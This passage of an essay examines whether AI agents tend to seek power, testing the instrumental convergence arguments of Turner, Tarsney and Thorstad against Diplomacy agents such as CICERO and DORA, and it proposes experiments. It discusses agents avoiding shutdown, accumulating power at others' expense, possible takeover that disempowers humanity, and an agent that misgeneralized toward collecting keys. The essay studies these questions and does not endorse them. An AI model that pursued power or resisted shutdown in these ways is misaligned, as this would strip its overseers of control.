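Seeking provinces without supply centers is stronger evidence, because holding them earns no points under any scoring rule. CICERO bargained over the English Channel, and an early version of DORA had an army in Tyrolia, next to Austria's home centers. Both agents sought provinces that were not part of their goals.

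Any competent planner would occupy provinces without supply centers if that helped it capture centers, whether or not some resources are useful for nearly every goal. An army also has to cross provinces like Tyrolia to reach the next center. Burgundy is valuable only for the centers around it, so an agent whose only goal was to have a fleet in the Black Sea would have little use for it.

The Welfare exploiter seems to provide the missing second goal. Conquest helped the exploiter score well under rules that deduct points for every unit, and it also helps players win standard Diplomacy. In Thorstad's terms, this is some evidence for Goal Realization, although both scores reward centers. It isn't evidence for Goal Pursuit, because researchers decided that the exploiter would conquer.

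The ordinary GPT-4 agents in those games are even slight evidence against Goal Pursuit, since they didn't try conquest, though they may not have detected the opportunity. Claude Opus 4, which reportedly refused to betray other players, is closer to Thorstad's bank example.

### What is optimal for most goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study what agents would do under many goals instead of one. They use *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent moves between states according to fixed rules and collects a reward in each state. They ask how many ways of assigning the rewards would make a particular action optimal.

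*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man, without its usual score, as one of its examples. A ghost will kill Pac-Man if he goes left, and the rest of the maze lies to the right. The paper simplifies this to three possible endings: he dies, gets a cherry or gets an apple. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible goals.

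| Value of dying | Value of the cherry | Value of the apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Survival helps achieve four of the six goals, because two of the three endings require it. None of the six goals includes staying alive for its own sake.

To make this general, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as an average over possible reward functions $R$:

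$$\mathrm{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $V_R^*$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from $s$ onward, and $R(s)$ is the reward it gets for already being in $s$. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

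Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's options include a relabeled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most goals. "Most" means that for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favor the state with more options as favor the other. Under some further conditions, moving toward the state with more options also tends to be optimal.

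Supply centers fit this picture only roughly. More centers allow more units, which can produce more final positions. But captures also remove options. Once owned, a center never becomes neutral again, so a player who takes Portugal can no longer reach a position where Portugal is neutral. Eliminating Austria rules out every position with an Austrian army, and any support Austria could have given.

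Thorstad mentions a similar argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. So it is far from obvious that a large power's options include a copy of a small power's, even after relabeling, or that the theorems apply to expansion in Diplomacy.

Turner and colleagues prove theorems about staying alive and keeping options open, but they only conjecture that agents accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also show that seeking power can be a detour. In one example, a path toward three possible end states gives an agent more power than a path toward only two of them. But the first path is longer and is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the agent can reach two of the three end states more directly by the other path.

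Their theorems assume that the agent plays optimally, which no Diplomacy program does. Turner and Tadepalli replace this assumption with *retargetability*. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If each setting that leads to the smaller set corresponds to $n$ separate settings that lead to the larger one, at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger set.

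A rule that makes the same choice whatever its settings is not retargetable. GreedyBot is much like this because it goes after nearby centers no matter what anyone wants from the game. DORA's training method should be retargetable, because researchers could train again from scratch with a new reward. But the theorem is about the share of rewards that would lead to a certain choice, and DORA's designers tried only two rewards, both based on centers.

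### When power is hard to rank

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more general model. An agent with randomly generated preferences chooses between branches of a decision tree, and each branch lets it bring about particular outcomes with particular probabilities. A goal is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the branch that serves the goal as the other branch, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it is certain to.

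In the simplest of Tarsney's definitions, an agent gains power when it can still bring about everything it could before, plus something new. He proves that power in this sense is strictly convergent. If the new options extend the old ones in every direction, power is absolutely convergent.

But most choices add some options and remove others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can be even weakly convergent. His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose a game has four possible results. A player with a *veto* can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A player with a *push* can raise the probability of any one result to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table shows each player's chance of a result it likes.

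| What the player wants | With the veto | With the push |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one result; the other three are equally good | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one result; the other three are equally bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent should prefer the veto if it is easy to please and the push if it is hard to please, so we can't predict which it will choose without knowing more about what it wants.

In Diplomacy, a player with one center whose unit is vital to stopping a solo win has something close to a veto but can achieve little else. A player with ten centers might be able to make several results more likely but be unable to rule any of them out. Even if most agents want power, the number of centers is a poor measure of how much power a position gives them.

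### A near-absolute prize

Tarsney thinks power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, so most agents would want it unless their prospects were already very good or the drawbacks were very large. He expects the instrumental convergence thesis to be much less informative about a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off attractive options.

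A solo winner in Diplomacy takes all or most of the points but does not gain the nearly absolute power in the first description. The game ends when a player owns 18 centers, so the winner never gets to use them. Until then, the board is much more like Tarsney's world of competing powers, in which others form a coalition against a leader. An agent that wanted something unrelated to centers would usually have no reason to seek a solo, and good reasons to avoid provoking everyone else.

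If play continued beyond 18 centers, a player with 30 could arrange most of the board as it liked, and Tarsney's argument would apply much better. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) similarly says that a greater proportion of settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. We should then expect more agents with random goals to try for control of the whole board, if they could get it easily, than to fight for one more center in 1901.

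Such a result would not persuade Thorstad that AI threatens humanity, because the argument for that threat needs a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. This claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems of Turner and colleagues establish it.

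One of his reasons applies directly to Diplomacy. Most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards may favor avoiding shutdown, but training doesn't shuffle rewards, so we can't infer from the count how likely a trained agent is to end up with one of those goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they add that this may be hard. DORA's designers likewise chose its reward because they wanted it to play Diplomacy well.

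A solo also involves none of the sacrifices Thorstad has in mind. The other players agreed to a game in which somebody might conquer them, and an agent with a sum-of-squares reward gives no weight to their interests. Its victories are therefore not evidence of whether an agent that did care about others would sacrifice their interests for power.

We also can't learn from Diplomacy when seeking power means taking it from others, a question Tarsney leaves open. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anyone's choice of toppings, so each has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others. Diplomacy's rules fix the answer in advance, because once the neutral centers are gone, a player can gain a center only if another player loses one.

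### Ambition without evolution

Some scientists think the desire for power comes from evolution, so they doubt that AI systems will seek it. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never needed to evolve, and so didn't develop the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. In remarks that appear in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), Steven Pinker says that stories of AI takeover project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, although intelligence itself doesn't include goals. According to *The Selfish Machine*, the optimists' argument implies that intelligent life that evolved in another galaxy might threaten us, but machines we build would not.

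The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the online argument that LeCun's article started. Stuart Russell replied to LeCun with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. In the version reprinted by the French blog Parlons Futur, the robot has "no desire for power" and "no built-in survival instinct", only the desire to fetch the coffee. It still has a reason to stay in working order, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

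DORA settles part of this disagreement. It has no evolutionary history and was trained without human games, but it learned to conquer more than half of Europe, so an agent doesn't need an evolved drive to behave like a conqueror. Agents that learned from human games or writing aren't evidence of this, because evolution shaped the people they learned from.

LeCun and Zador could accept that DORA seeks supply centers. They doubt that a drive for dominance would appear in a machine by itself, and DORA's came from its designers, who gave it a score that rewarded conquest. In their account, natural selection similarly rewarded dominance in humans. DORA also fits Pinker's remark about goals, since its designers could have used the same search and training methods with a different reward.

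Defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis agree with Pinker on this point. According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, as Tarsney summarizes it, intelligence has no intrinsic relationship to final goals. The two sides disagree about agents whose goals include neither power nor territory, and no Diplomacy researcher has built such an agent.

The closest parallel to Russell's robot is an agent sending an army to Tyrolia. The agent wasn't specifically rewarded for occupying Tyrolia and needed no built-in preference for it to move there. This supports Russell's point that an agent can pursue a means without having an instinct for it. It doesn't show how many different goals would lead an agent to the same means.

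Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues in *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that both sides should have fixed an environment and their beliefs about the agent's objective, then debated the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it. Diplomacy is a fixed, well-understood environment, so researchers could estimate these probabilities by experiment.

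### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would train agents on random goals, much like removing the score from Pac-Man. Each agent would learn by DORA's method, but its reward would depend on how well the final position met a randomly chosen goal. One agent might be rewarded for ending with an Italian army in Denmark and no fleet in the Black Sea. Games would last a fixed number of years, even if a player reached 18 centers, and the other six players would follow the same policies in every game.

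Some goals would lead an agent to take a few centers even if centers brought no new units, so the experiment needs a control. In a second version of the game, no player could have more units than it started with, however many centers it owned. If agents held more centers halfway through the normal game than agents with the same goals held halfway through the control, the likely reason would be that new units are useful. With 40 goals and no real effect, agents would hold more centers in the normal game for 30 or more of the goals by chance only about 0.1 percent of the time.

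How the experimenters describe a position could also affect the result. Thorstad demonstrates the problem by taking an environment in which most goals favor avoiding shutdown and replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favor going there, even though the agent might do nothing there but count sheep.

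Diplomacy has a similar problem. If every arrangement of units has its own random reward, a player with 15 units can choose among vastly more rewards than a player with three, so expansion is almost automatically attractive for most goals. But if the rewards depend only on what happens in two or three provinces, a small army may be enough. The experimenters would have to try both kinds of reward, because a result that held for only one would be much less convincing.

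Goals written by hand would be easier to interpret. An agent could earn points for keeping a fleet in the English Channel, for Austria's survival, or for every turn without a battle. The fleet needs only one center to support it, so a test of the first goal could check whether an agent playing England takes more than the three it starts with. More units could guard the fleet, but expanding would also make enemies. Bostrom notes that competitors of similar power may not find more resources worthwhile, so the agent might sensibly choose not to expand.

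At least one of these goals should be one that expansion harms, such as surviving with as few centers as possible. If an agent trained for that goal still expanded, the training would have failed, and captures under the other goals would be suspect too.

An easier experiment is to check whether an agent still captures centers on the last fall turn. A center captured then can't support a unit that will ever move, so an agent that takes centers only as a means to something else should stop taking them. CICERO's games in the 2022 league ended on a known date, but they can't answer the question because sum-of-squares scoring rewards last-minute captures. Researchers could instead give SearchBot a new value network that predicts draw-size scores, without changing the rest of the program.

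They would then compare SearchBot's captures in the final fall with those in earlier years. Captures that eliminate a player or prevent a solo shouldn't count, since those raise a draw-size score. The rest wouldn't affect SearchBot's score, but it would make some of them by chance, so they would also need the capture rate of a program that picks at random from the same candidate orders. If SearchBot took many more centers than the random program, the likely cause would be human habit, because all its candidates come from a policy that imitates people.

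A fourth experiment would let a game continue after a player has won and its score is fixed, so further conquest would be pointless. To discourage accidental captures, the experimenters could impose a small penalty for each attack. An agent that wanted centers only in order to win should stop attacking, while one that valued centers for themselves would accept the penalty and continue.

Agents trained under the normal rules have never seen a position after a win, so they might keep capturing centers out of habit. Thorstad describes a similar case, in which Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as agents grow more capable and train in more varied environments. A Diplomacy agent that kept conquering after its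 win was certain would fail the fourth test, because its captures would no longer serve any goal its designers had given it, but its behavior would hardly reassure anyone who worries about machines that gather power.
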